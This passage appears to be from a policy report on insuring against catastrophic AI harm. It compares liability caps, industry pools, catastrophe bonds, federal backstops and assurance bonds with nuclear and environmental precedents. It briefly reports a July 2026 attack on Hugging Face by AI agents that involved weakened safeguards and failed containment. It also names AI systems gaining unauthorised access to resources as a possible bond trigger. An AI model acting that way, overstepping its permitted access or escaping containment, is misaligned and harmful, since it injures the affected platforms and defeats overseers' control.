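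Neither mandate would do much without liability. An insurer owes nothing for harm its customer is not liable for, so it has no reason to price or prevent that harm. The Institute for Law & AI makes this objection in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It reads the draft as suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies internalise their costs.

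### Insurers or auditors chosen by developers

Weil offers his mandate as an alternative to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government licenses to certify that developers meet its safety goals. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such bodies. Supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than officials do and can update standards more quickly.

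Weil's main objection is that the developer would usually choose and pay the body that certifies it. An auditor that wants repeat business has reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. Some schemes, such as the one in California's bill SB 813, also shield certified developers from tort liability, which gives them less reason to reduce dangers beyond what certification requires.

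Weil argues that to identify lenient auditors and revoke their licences, the government would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments, and the schemes exist because governments lack that expertise. An insurer, by contrast, loses money on claims if it sets premiums too low and loses customers if it sets them too high. It could hire the same experts as an auditor, and its own money would remain at risk for as long as the policy ran.

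Supporters of independent auditors often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings. He thinks manufacturer-funded testing works now because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it. He considers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, a better model. It rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, which matters to insurers because they pay when their customers injure other people.

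Cyber insurance suggests a reply to Weil. Cyber insurers' customers also shopped around, and the insurers kept their inspections light to please them. Fear of claims corrects this only if claims arrive reasonably often. Suppose an insurer prices the $10 billion policy as if the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 a year, when it is 1 in 100. It charges $10 million for cover that should cost $100 million, and has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time it takes customers from any rival that charges the right price. The underwriters who sold the policy may have been promoted or retired before anyone discovers the mistake.

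Trout thinks experienced insurers have learned to guard against this by charging more for uncertain risks, and regulators check whether insurers could pay their claims. An insurer also has more to lose than an auditor, which mainly risks its reputation and licence. Weil's argument is therefore convincing for harms that happen every few years and that an insurer could survive. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, as he acknowledges, because an insurer that would be bankrupted has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

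For these extreme risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. Officials overseeing the dangers that premiums do not reflect would need to understand AI, which takes away part of his proposal's appeal. He argues that a government could run an insurance mandate without AI expertise, because it would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary rules of conduct.

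Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable losses reduce the catastrophic risk as well. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. Both could contribute to a far worse accident, so an insurer that demanded better containment to avoid ordinary claims would make that accident less likely too. But the overlap is incomplete. Like the example firm, an insurer with a $10 billion limit gains nothing from a measure that would cut the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion.

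## Pools, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

A $10 billion policy would leave $40 billion of a $50 billion accident uninsured. Firms in the same industry can share such losses in a pool, and investors can put up money by buying catastrophe bonds. A government can also provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a set level. The United States has a pool for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which at first also included a federal backstop. Congress wanted to guarantee compensation for the public and to reassure firms that feared enormous claims. Several proposals for frontier AI borrow from this scheme.

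### How the nuclear scheme pays

The table shows who pays as the damage to the public rises. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | Private insurers, in return for a yearly premium | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
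| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 per cent more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The pool holds no money before an accident. Each owner promises to contribute afterwards, up to $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that limit the owners would together pay about $2.3 billion a year and take almost seven years to pay in full. The limit protects them from sudden ruin but makes victims of a large accident wait. A federal court must also approve a plan for ranking the claims before more than 15 per cent of the money is paid out, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

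The owners owe nothing above the cap. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation and sets out a procedure, but does not specify a source of money. The government originally promised a fixed amount, adding $500 million in 1957 to the $60 million of cover that private insurers offered. From 1975 Congress replaced the federal money with owners' contributions, and in November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence, private cover and these contributions together passed the original total of $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as the effective end of the federal obligation for large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts still have the old limit, and the government pays whatever part of the $560 million their insurance does not cover.

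The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, gives governments a larger explicit role. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the convention provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed jointly by several states.

The American cap is high for liability insurance but lower than the damage from the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan above $200 billion, while the Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the American scheme would provide up to $47.8 billion for three reactors at one site, because the owners' contributions apply to each reactor that has an accident.

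### One party to sue

Reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. A family that has to leave its home therefore does not need to find out whether the operator, the builder or the maker of a valve was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

Channelling also helps insurers. If all three firms had ordinary policies, one accident could lead to claims on all three policies, and every insurer would need to hold capital for it. American property and liability policies therefore exclude nuclear accidents, and one group of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes the liability cover and knows how much it could owe at each site.

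The drawback is that a valve maker has less to fear from a lawsuit. The operator has to discipline its suppliers instead, by inspecting their work and switching to other suppliers. This may be reasonable in a nuclear plant, where the operator knows the equipment well and runs it for decades.

### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. Their staff advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned unspent money. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Lawsuits continued until 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses.

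The other reactor owners paid nothing, because the damage stayed within the private cover. No American accident has exceeded that cover since, so nobody has tested whether utilities would pay promptly for a catastrophe at another company's plant. The record is good evidence that channelling can get money quickly to victims of a modest accident. The $71 million understates the accident's cost because it excludes the roughly $973 million spent cleaning up the reactor. Liability insurance does not cover such cleanup, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires owners to carry $1.06 billion of separate property insurance at each site.

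### What the cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy, since owners don't have to insure against damage above it. Its value is the expected damage above the cap, or

subsidy = average of max(D − C, 0),

where D is the damage from accidents in a year and C is the cap. Estimating this requires a probability for accidents that have never happened.

*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated that expected damage above the liability cap was $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million. Dubin and Rothwell used premiums for the first $160 million of cover to infer how likely insurers thought moderate losses were, and took the chance of a worst-case loss from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate. They then fitted a log-logistic distribution to both and used it to calculate the expected damage above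 the cap.

The estimated subsidy depends heavily on how fast the probability of an accident falls as its size grows. Suppose that damage above $160 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the worst case is $500 billion and the cap is $16 billion. The subsidy is about $0.6 million a year if an accident ten times as large is a tenth as likely, but about $15 million a year if an accident has to be a hundred times as large to be a tenth as likely. Premiums for small losses are not enough to determine which assumption is right, so Dubin and Rothwell also needed an official estimate of the worst case.

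Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) raised a more basic problem in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on Dubin and Rothwell's article of the same title. They argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the terms of the insurance contracts and had overstated the subsidy by a factor of between four and ten. That would reduce the $60 million figure to between $6 million and $15 million.

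Grist reports that the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, estimated the subsidy at about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. The agency relied on the 1990 study, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, so the estimate is not independent support for a large subsidy. If the study misread the contracts, the agency's figure probably contains the same mistake.

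The estimates also depend on what one assumes would happen without the act. Rothwell later concluded that it had given the industry "no direct subsidy", according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Without the act, a utility would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if an accident exceeded its coverage. Compared with that outcome, the cap costs victims little, and they gain the contributions of all the other owners. The critics instead compare the act with a world in which owners pay for all the damage they cause. Their figure better measures how much of its full cost nuclear power avoids, though limited liability would let owners avoid much of that cost even without the act.

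### Free and priced backstops

The United States also has a backstop for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Some airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, so they grounded aircraft and stopped construction. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from a major attack. The government charges insurers no premium in advance, but it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They note that the nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a small net revenue.

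The hypothetical accident from the earlier sections shows why the price matters. The accident would cost $50 billion, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve its chance. Suppose the government promises to pay everything above $10 billion. The table shows how likely the accident must be each year before a strictly liable firm with no other insurance would buy the precaution.

| Backstop above $10 billion | Developer that could pay $50 billion | Firm with assets of $2 billion |
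|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 830 | 1 in 33 |
| Free, or for a fixed fee | 1 in 167 | 1 in 33 |
| For a fee equal to the expected payout | 1 in 830 | 1 in 700 |

A free backstop makes the rich developer less careful, because it now has only $10 billion to lose. The poorer firm never stood to lose more than $2 billion, so the backstop helps its victims without changing its behaviour. A fee that falls when the firm takes precautions restores the rich developer's incentive to be careful and creates one for the poorer firm. At odds of 1 in 100, the poorer firm would owe a fee of $200 million a year even after buying the precaution. It would close, because that is as much as it earns from the whole activity.

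The price has to depend on what the firm does. For many years, the nuclear scheme's indemnity fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an owner could reduce it only by building a smaller plant. Setting a fee that depends on the firm's conduct also requires someone to estimate the odds of harm. In this example, the fee would be $4 million a year at the lowest estimate and $400 million at the highest.

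Firms may already expect a free government backstop even if none is promised, because few people would believe that a government would refuse to rescue an essential industry or help disaster victims. Promising nothing therefore doesn't remove the incentive to be careless, and an explicit scheme with a sensible fee could make firms more careful than they are now.

### A capped liability for developers

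Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply the nuclear liability model to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, fall only on the AI system's developer, and be capped by law. Developers would have to insure up to the cap. Trout chooses developers because they can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and because users control less of what a system does as it becomes more autonomous.

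He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can lose, so a cap well above the firm's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make the firm bear more of the harm than it does today. He also expects insurance without a cap to be unaffordable. He thinks raising the cap far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful and would mostly reduce how much development they do.

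But if an activity remains very dangerous after every reasonable precaution, the right response may be to do less of it, and the cap removes part of the reason to do so. Trout replies that frontier AI may benefit many people who do not pay for it. That is a good argument if the benefits are large and the remaining danger is small.

A more practical objection is that insurers cannot supply anything like $200 billion. After more than sixty years of insuring nuclear power, they offer $500 million per site. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity for AI, as they did for nuclear power, but a cap within reach of private cover would be far lower than his $200 billion. The trigger is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear power, where inspectors can measure a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about which AI incidents qualify for cover.

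### Fees set by a survey of experts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity for harms that no insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee before each training run above a certain size. An official agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they are in a yearly survey. Trout prefers this to Weil's proposal for punitive damages, partly because developers could see more clearly from a fee which dangers they must reduce.

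An ordinary survey gives experts no reason to think hard or answer honestly, and nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

so it pays well when it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The average is a geometric mean, and a separate reward encourages accurate predictions.

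The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose experts are asked whether a planned model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Either 80 or 20 per cent of them privately think it does, and at the outset the two possibilities are equally likely. An expert who thinks it does will see an 80 per cent chance that she is in the majority, and will predict that 68 per cent of the answers will be "yes". An expert who thinks it doesn't will predict 32 per cent.

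If the true share is 80 per cent, the average prediction is only about 58 per cent, so "yes" is surprisingly common. With a payment of $1,000 times the score, each expert who answers "yes" earns $313 and each who answers "no" loses $621. If the true share is 20 per cent, those who answer "yes" lose $621 and those who answer "no" earn $313. As long as nearly everyone else is honest, the worried expert therefore expects to gain $126 by answering honestly and to lose $434 by lying.

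A developer would give up $434 to save millions on its fee. Trout suggests paying far larger rewards, or ignoring a developer's answers when the government sets that developer's fee. The great majority of respondents would be independent experts. The government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Nobody could survey the experts privately beforehand, because a respondent who knew the others' answers could defeat the scoring.

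These measures may lead experts to answer honestly, but their answers can still be wrong. If all of them overlook the same danger, as everyone once overlooked the threat to the ozone layer, the survey results won't reflect it. The experts may also disagree as widely as before, and the size of the fee would then depend on how the government averaged their estimates. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

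He also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. If the fee depended only on that, a developer could reduce it by training a smaller model but not by making a large one safer. The nuclear fee has the same fault, so the survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards.

The fees could help pay for those safeguards. Under a matching rule called quadratic financing, a research project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The rule favours research that several rivals find useful, which each of them has least reason to fund alone.

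### Developers who pay for one another

The nuclear pool makes every owner help pay for another owner's accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the same for AI. If a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would owe the rest, with riskier developers paying more. The formula for measuring risk might include a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

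Suppose an accident does $125 billion of damage (Friedman's figure for Hurricane Katrina) and the responsible developer can pay only $25 billion. A rival with a 30 per cent share would owe $30 billion of the remaining $100 billion. If it put the chance of such an accident at 1 in 100 a year, it would expect to lose $300 million a year through another developer's carelessness. Friedman argues that developers would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, perhaps with an exemption from competition law.

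Nuclear operators offer some support for this. Members of their mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. But nuclear operators had other reasons to police each other, since they shared a fragile reputation and feared stricter regulation. They also do not race to build the first reactor of a new kind, whereas AI developers race each other and guard the technical secrets that a rival would need to see to inspect them.

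Sharing losses might make each developer less careful. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the other developers only after the responsible one has spent everything it has, so that it gains nothing from their payments. Charging them earlier might save a developer whose survival was useful, but would need further safeguards, such as treating their payments as loans. His formula also rewards developers more clearly for being small than for being careful. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held the responsible developer liable.

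The more serious weakness is that a catastrophe could ruin the whole AI industry at once. After a nuclear accident, the owners of 95 reactors could mostly keep selling electricity and pay in instalments. After an AI catastrophe, a handful of developers might all lose their customers and investors in the same month, which would leave the pool short of money when victims needed it.

### Bonds that pay after an AI disaster

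A catastrophe bond raises money for claims before a disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose these bonds for frontier AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would pay into a separate company, which would keep the money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards claims and the investors would lose it.

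Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

coupon = e + m × e,

where e is the expected yearly loss as a share of the investors' money and m is a multiple that compensates them for the risk. They assume an expected loss of 2 per cent and a multiple of four to six, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold between $350 million and $500 million. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

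The trigger for an AI catastrophe bond could be a court award, which is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would allow quick payment but might miss a real disaster or trigger payment for a harmless event. Using the industry's total losses would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but would give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, such as setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out when a court confirms liability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) also identifies the lack of a suitable trigger as the main obstacle to AI catastrophe bonds.

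To encourage safety, the coupon would vary with a Catastrophic Risk Index based on independent audits of each developer. This incentive is weak at the proposed scale, because each developer's share of the bonds would be at most $100 million. A better rating that cut the coupon from 14 to 10 per cent would save a developer at most $4 million a year, which would not cover the $30 million precaution or a week's delay in releasing an important model.

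Reti and Weil also hope that the price would show what investors think of the danger. But a 14 per cent coupon could reflect an expected loss of 2 per cent and a multiple of six, or an expected loss of 4 per cent and a multiple of 2.5. Investors in a new kind of bond would probably demand a high multiple, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a high coupon reflected that demand or an expectation of large losses. Investors would also worry about losing money on the bonds just as AI shares fell. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more than investors do, and that somebody would still have to do the expensive risk assessment. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover.

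### A federal layer for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The government could make safety practices a condition of eligibility.

This division gives the industry less responsibility than the nuclear scheme does. Under Price-Anderson, reactor owners pay for accidents too large for the private policy, while the proposed AI pool would cover smaller losses and leave the largest to taxpayers. Unless each developer paid a fee that reflected its risk, the federal layer would reduce the care developers take, as the free backstop does in the example.

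Industry support for a government backstop was tentative in 2026. The July report by Trout and colleagues, whose co-authors include employees of Aon, QBE, Generali, Anthropic and OpenAI, lists a backstop as one of several ways to cover AI catastrophes. They suggest that the government could require security measures, disclosure and premiums in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, which no private evaluator could produce. The report leaves a full discussion of backstops to a later paper, and being named as a co-author does not imply agreement with all of it, so it falls well short of an industry request to Congress.

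*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme could cover the largest losses but has weak political prospects in the near term, because no large AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act. The terrorism programme was created only after a major attack. If Congress waited for an AI disaster, it would be bargaining with an industry in crisis and would find it hard to insist on a proper price for the backstop.

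### Harm that leaves nobody to pay

All these arrangements depend on somebody being able to pay after the disaster. Suppose an AI system caused $16 trillion of harm, the estimate given earlier for COVID-19's harm in the United States. Trout's $200 billion cap would cover a little over 1 per cent of that. The rival developers in Friedman's scheme would go bankrupt alongside the one responsible. Catastrophe bonds worth $500 million would cover 0.003 per cent. A federal reinsurer could borrow and tax, but the bill would be about half of the country's annual output.

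A still worse catastrophe might leave no courts or financial markets, or no people. A promise to pay afterwards would then be worthless, and its sellers would have no reason to price the danger. An investor who expects to lose money in a flood will ask for a higher coupon, but he has no reason to ask for one to cover human extinction, because the money would be no use to him either way. Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against such a harm.

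Trout's indemnity fee is the exception, because the developer pays it before training the model. The government's promise of compensation would be empty, but the fee would still make dangerous training more expensive, and the research it funded could still be useful. Trout accepts that his scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax on expected harm. Setting the fee therefore requires a figure for both the harm and its probability, and there is no agreed sum for the end of humanity. Even if the harm were set at $16 trillion, the fee would be $1.6 billion a year at odds of 1 in 10,000 and $160 billion at odds of 1 in 100. The largest developers could afford the lower fee, but the higher one would stop most of them from training new models.

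## Assurance bonds: posting the worst case in advance

A firm posts an assurance bond in advance and recovers it if the feared harm does not occur. The bond works like the deposit on a glass bottle, which customers get back only if they return the bottle. In the early 1970s the economists Robert Solow and Edwin Mills separately proposed a similar fee on materials that could damage the environment. Solow would have set it at the social cost of disposing of the material in the most harmful way possible. The Miller Act of 1935 similarly requires contractors on American federal construction projects to post a bond, which they forfeit if they do not finish the work as agreed.

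### How the scheme works

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, extended the idea of a refundable deposit from known harms, such as those of a discarded bottle, to activities so new that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. He relied on the economist George Shackle, who thought that people in this position consider how much an outcome would surprise them, not how probable it is. Shackle thought they focus on a very bad outcome that they would not find hard to believe, which he called the focus loss. In Perrings's example, the Chernobyl accident may not have changed the odds of a meltdown at similar reactors, but it made one much easier to believe.

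Even a very new activity has some familiar parts. A plant that makes a new chemical may have ordinary boilers, and engineers know how often boilers explode. Perrings would therefore set the bond by the rule

bond = f(expected harm from the familiar parts + focus loss from the new parts),

where f is zero when the total is zero and rises with it. The authority multiplies the cost of a boiler explosion by its probability, but it counts the worst believable harm from the chemical in full, as if it were certain to happen.

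Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, turned this into a policy:

1. The authority charges the firm directly for any damage it is known to cause.
2. It also sets a bond equal to the current best estimate of the largest harm the activity might do in future.
3. The firm pays the bond into an escrow account, which earns interest.
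4. If the firm proves that the suspected harm has not occurred or will not occur, it recovers the bond and part of the interest.
5. If harm does occur, the authority uses the bond to repair the damage and compensate the victims.

In the version that Costanza and Cornwell describe, the firm recovers part of its bond early whenever it shows that the worst case is smaller than the authority first thought.

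This reverses the burden of proof in a lawsuit. The daughters who sued the makers of DES had to prove whose pills had injured them. If the companies had posted bonds, they would have had to prove that the drug was harmless to get their money back, and every year of doubt would have cost them money. Costanza and Cornwell also think firms respond more strongly to a cost they bear now than to a possible lawsuit in twenty years. They cite studies in which people's choices depended more on when they learned about a cost than on its expected size.

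### What a $50 billion bond costs

Suppose the hypothetical firm from earlier sections had to post a bond for its $50 billion accident, borrowed the money at 7 per cent and earned 4 per cent on the escrow account. The bond would then cost the firm a net 3 per cent, or $1.5 billion, a year. That is three times the highest estimate of the expected harm, $500 million a year, and 300 times the lowest.

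Costanza and Cornwell expect the carrying cost to be small on average, because the money in the account remains invested. But a surety charges a fee to guarantee a bond, which they put at 1 to 5 per cent of the bond, so a $50 billion guarantee would cost between $500 million and $2.5 billion. The example firm would probably have to pay more, since this range comes from ordinary contracts such as construction. A surety can reclaim what it pays out from the firm, but this firm has only $2 billion. The surety would bear the other $48 billion and, like an insurer, would need capital to match. At the 10 per cent return used earlier, that capital would cost $4.8 billion a year. A bank that lent the firm the money would face the same loss.

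If the firm somehow posted the whole sum, it would no longer be judgment-proof. It would buy the $30 million precaution whenever it thought the benefit to society exceeded the price. Victims could collect damages from the money already in the account, even if the company went bankrupt.

But the firm earns only $200 million a year from the activity, so it would not post the bond. The table shows how much the firm would have left if the authority lowered its estimate of the worst case.

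| Worst case, and so the bond | Carrying cost per year at 3 per cent | Left from earnings of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | A loss of $1.3 billion |
| $25 billion | $750 million | A loss of $550 million |
| $10 billion | $300 million | A loss of $100 million |
| $5 billion | $150 million | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $170 million |

The firm breaks even at a bond of about $6.7 billion. If its managers thought they had a 1 in 100 chance each year of forfeiting the bond, they would wait until it fell to $5 billion. Perrings compares the firm to a job seeker who turns down offers until one is good enough. The firm keeps studying its new activity until the bond is low enough for the activity to be profitable, or gives up. An authority that wants more research before a launch can get it by keeping the bond high.

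The size of the bond doesn't depend on the odds of an accident, which is useful when nobody knows them but wasteful if they turn out to be low. If the true chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, the bond stops an activity that earns $200 million a year and causes $5 million of expected harm. A tax set at the right amount would let the activity continue.

### Paying firms to find out

Evidence that halves the estimated worst case, from $50 billion to $25 billion, saves a firm $750 million a year in carrying costs on its bond. Perrings shows that a profit-maximising firm will spend on research until one more dollar reduces the expected cost of the bond by only a dollar. A $200 million study with a one in three chance of halving the bond would be worth funding, since it would save an average of $250 million in the first year. Liability alone gives a judgment-proof firm no such incentive to fund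 research.

The example firm could not afford to operate with a $25 billion bond either. It could start only if evidence lowered the estimated worst case by about 87 per cent. The incentive to do research is therefore strongest for firms that earn enough to afford the bond while they look for ways to reduce it.

The size of the bond also depends more on evidence about how much harm an accident could do than on evidence about how likely it is. Suppose a study showed that the chance of the accident was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100. Expected harm would fall by 99 per cent, but the accident would still cost $50 billion if it happened, so the bond might not change at all. The bond would fall only if the authority decided the accident was too implausible to consider, and then it might fall a long way at once.

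Someone can always imagine a worse disaster, so an authority that sets the bond at the largest harm anyone can reasonably conjecture still has to judge probability when it decides what is reasonable. If one official bases the bond on an accident that costs $50 billion and another on a chain of failures that costs $500 billion, the firm's cost of carrying the bond is ten times higher under the second.

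Firms would also try to influence the estimate. Perrings expects firm-funded research to play down the harm, and his model assumes that it never raises the bond. A firm has good reason to commission studies that might reassure the authority and to avoid any that might uncover a new danger. In part, Perrings would address this by spending the bond's interest on public research. At 4 per cent, a $50 billion bond would pay for $2 billion of research a year, and a more alarming activity would automatically generate more research funding. The firm would lose that interest, so its carrying cost would rise from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. Costanza and Perrings would return part of the interest, so the cost would fall between those two figures.

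### An experiment with a computer game

Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the idea on 36 volunteers. The volunteers included staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, public policy students at the University of Maryland, and students and faculty from a biological laboratory and the University of Stockholm. Each ran an imaginary firm for 60 simulated years, deciding how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. Players were instructed to maximise profit, but were also told that they might want to think about environmental damage.

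Every game began with the firm paying for damage after it occurred. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond. The firm posted a worst-case sum once, then received a refund each year that was larger when it polluted less. A random number drawn at the start of each game determined how much the firm paid for a given amount of damage. This number represented a polluter's uncertainty about whether it would get caught and how much a court would make it pay.

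Cornwell and Costanza scored players by total profit divided by total waste. The bond had a built-in advantage on this measure. In 33 runs with nobody playing, the average score was 9.7 under the bond and 4.6 without it, partly because the firm earned interest. Cornwell and Costanza subtracted these averages from the players' scores before comparing the two systems.

They report that over 101 games, firms produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the bond as with it. The bond raised a player's score by 7 to 8 points in regressions that controlled for practice, age and several other factors. All the scores above 20 came from the bond years.

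The figure of four is hard to interpret, because subtracting a different number from each side changes the ratio between them. The order of play is a more serious problem. The bond always came second, and players were getting better, with scores rising from one game to the next. The switch to the bond also paused the game for an information screen, which gave players a chance to rethink their strategy. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from experience or the pause. A better test would have started half the games with the bond.

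The experiment also did not test the parts of a bond scheme that matter most under deep uncertainty. The computer fixed the worst case in advance, so nobody had to estimate it, and players could not commission research that might reduce it. Cornwell and Costanza expected the bond to help most when players were least sure what they would have to pay for damage, but they found no such difference. They suggest this was because the players were not told how uncertain their payments were. The game gives some support to the claim that people pollute less when a refund depends on it, which the bottle deposit had already made plausible.

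### Cash, trust and contracts

Employers have a similar problem with workers they cannot watch. A worker could post a bond and lose it if the employer caught him shirking, yet few employers ask for one. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) used labour economists' work on this to identify three obstacles to environmental bonds: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions. A revised version appeared in *Ecological Economics* in 1993.

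Liquidity is the most obvious obstacle. A worker with no savings cannot post a bond even if he is honest, and the example firm cannot post $50 billion even if its plant is safe. Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds favour large firms, but reply that a business unable to pay for the damage it might do should not pass that cost on to the public. Small firms could form associations to post bonds together, or switch to activities that need only small ones. This is a good answer when there is a safer way to make the same product. When the dangerous method is the only one, only firms that can afford the bond may use it, so a careful small firm can be shut out while a careless large one continues.

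Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the money. An employer who keeps the bonds of workers he dismisses has a reason to accuse them of shirking, and a government short of revenue might find reasons not to refund $50 billion. A firm that expected to lose its bond whatever the evidence showed would treat it as a tax and stop paying for research. Costanza and Cornwell suggest giving the bonds to an independent agency and letting a quasi-judicial body use the latest scientific evidence to settle disputes over refunds. Separating the agency from the government's budget would also help, since officials who gain nothing by keeping a bond have less reason to withhold it. Officials may also err in the firm's favour. American regulators have often set mine bonds too low to pay for restoring the land, and some mining companies found it cheaper to forfeit their bonds than to restore the land.

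The third obstacle is hard to remove because a bond needs terms that a court can enforce. Shogren and colleagues use the example of farm pollution. Fertiliser washes off hundreds of fields into the same river, and nobody can easily tell how much came from which farm. A bond that covered only a farmer's own share of the harm would therefore require a measurement that nobody can make. If the bond covered all harm to the river instead, each farmer's deposit would depend on his neighbours' behaviour.

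Putting the burden of proof on the firm does not remove the need to list possible harms in the contract, because no firm can prove that its product has no undiscovered effects. An authority that demanded such proof would never return the money, so in practice the contract needs an end date and a list of things to check. If the makers of CFCs had posted thirty-year bonds when production began around 1930, the authority would have returned them before the first clear warning about the ozone layer in 1974. The bonds would also have been small, because the gases seemed harmless. A bond can only give firms a reason to investigate harms that somebody has already thought of, and Perrings concedes that it cannot remove the possibility of surprise.

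### The case of nanotechnology

Materials built from particles a few billionths of a metre across can behave differently from the same substances in bulk. In *Ecologic* (2010), the law professor Douglas Kysar proposed bonds for products that release such particles. He argued that bonds suit these materials because their dangers and benefits are both very uncertain.

Regulators usually choose between cost-benefit analysis and a strict version of the precautionary principle. If they use cost-benefit analysis, they add up a rule's costs and savings, and a harm that nobody can yet estimate tends to count for little, so they may allow a particle that turns out to be toxic. If they use the precautionary principle, they forbid the particle until somebody shows that it is safe, and may lose a valuable medicine or a cheaper way to clean water. Kysar thinks that advocates of cost-benefit analysis appreciate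 how unpredictable markets are but not how unpredictable nature is, and that advocates of precaution make the opposite mistake. He credits bonds with "symmetric humility" because they let a firm go ahead with a product of unknown value as long as it posts enough money to cover the harm the product might do.

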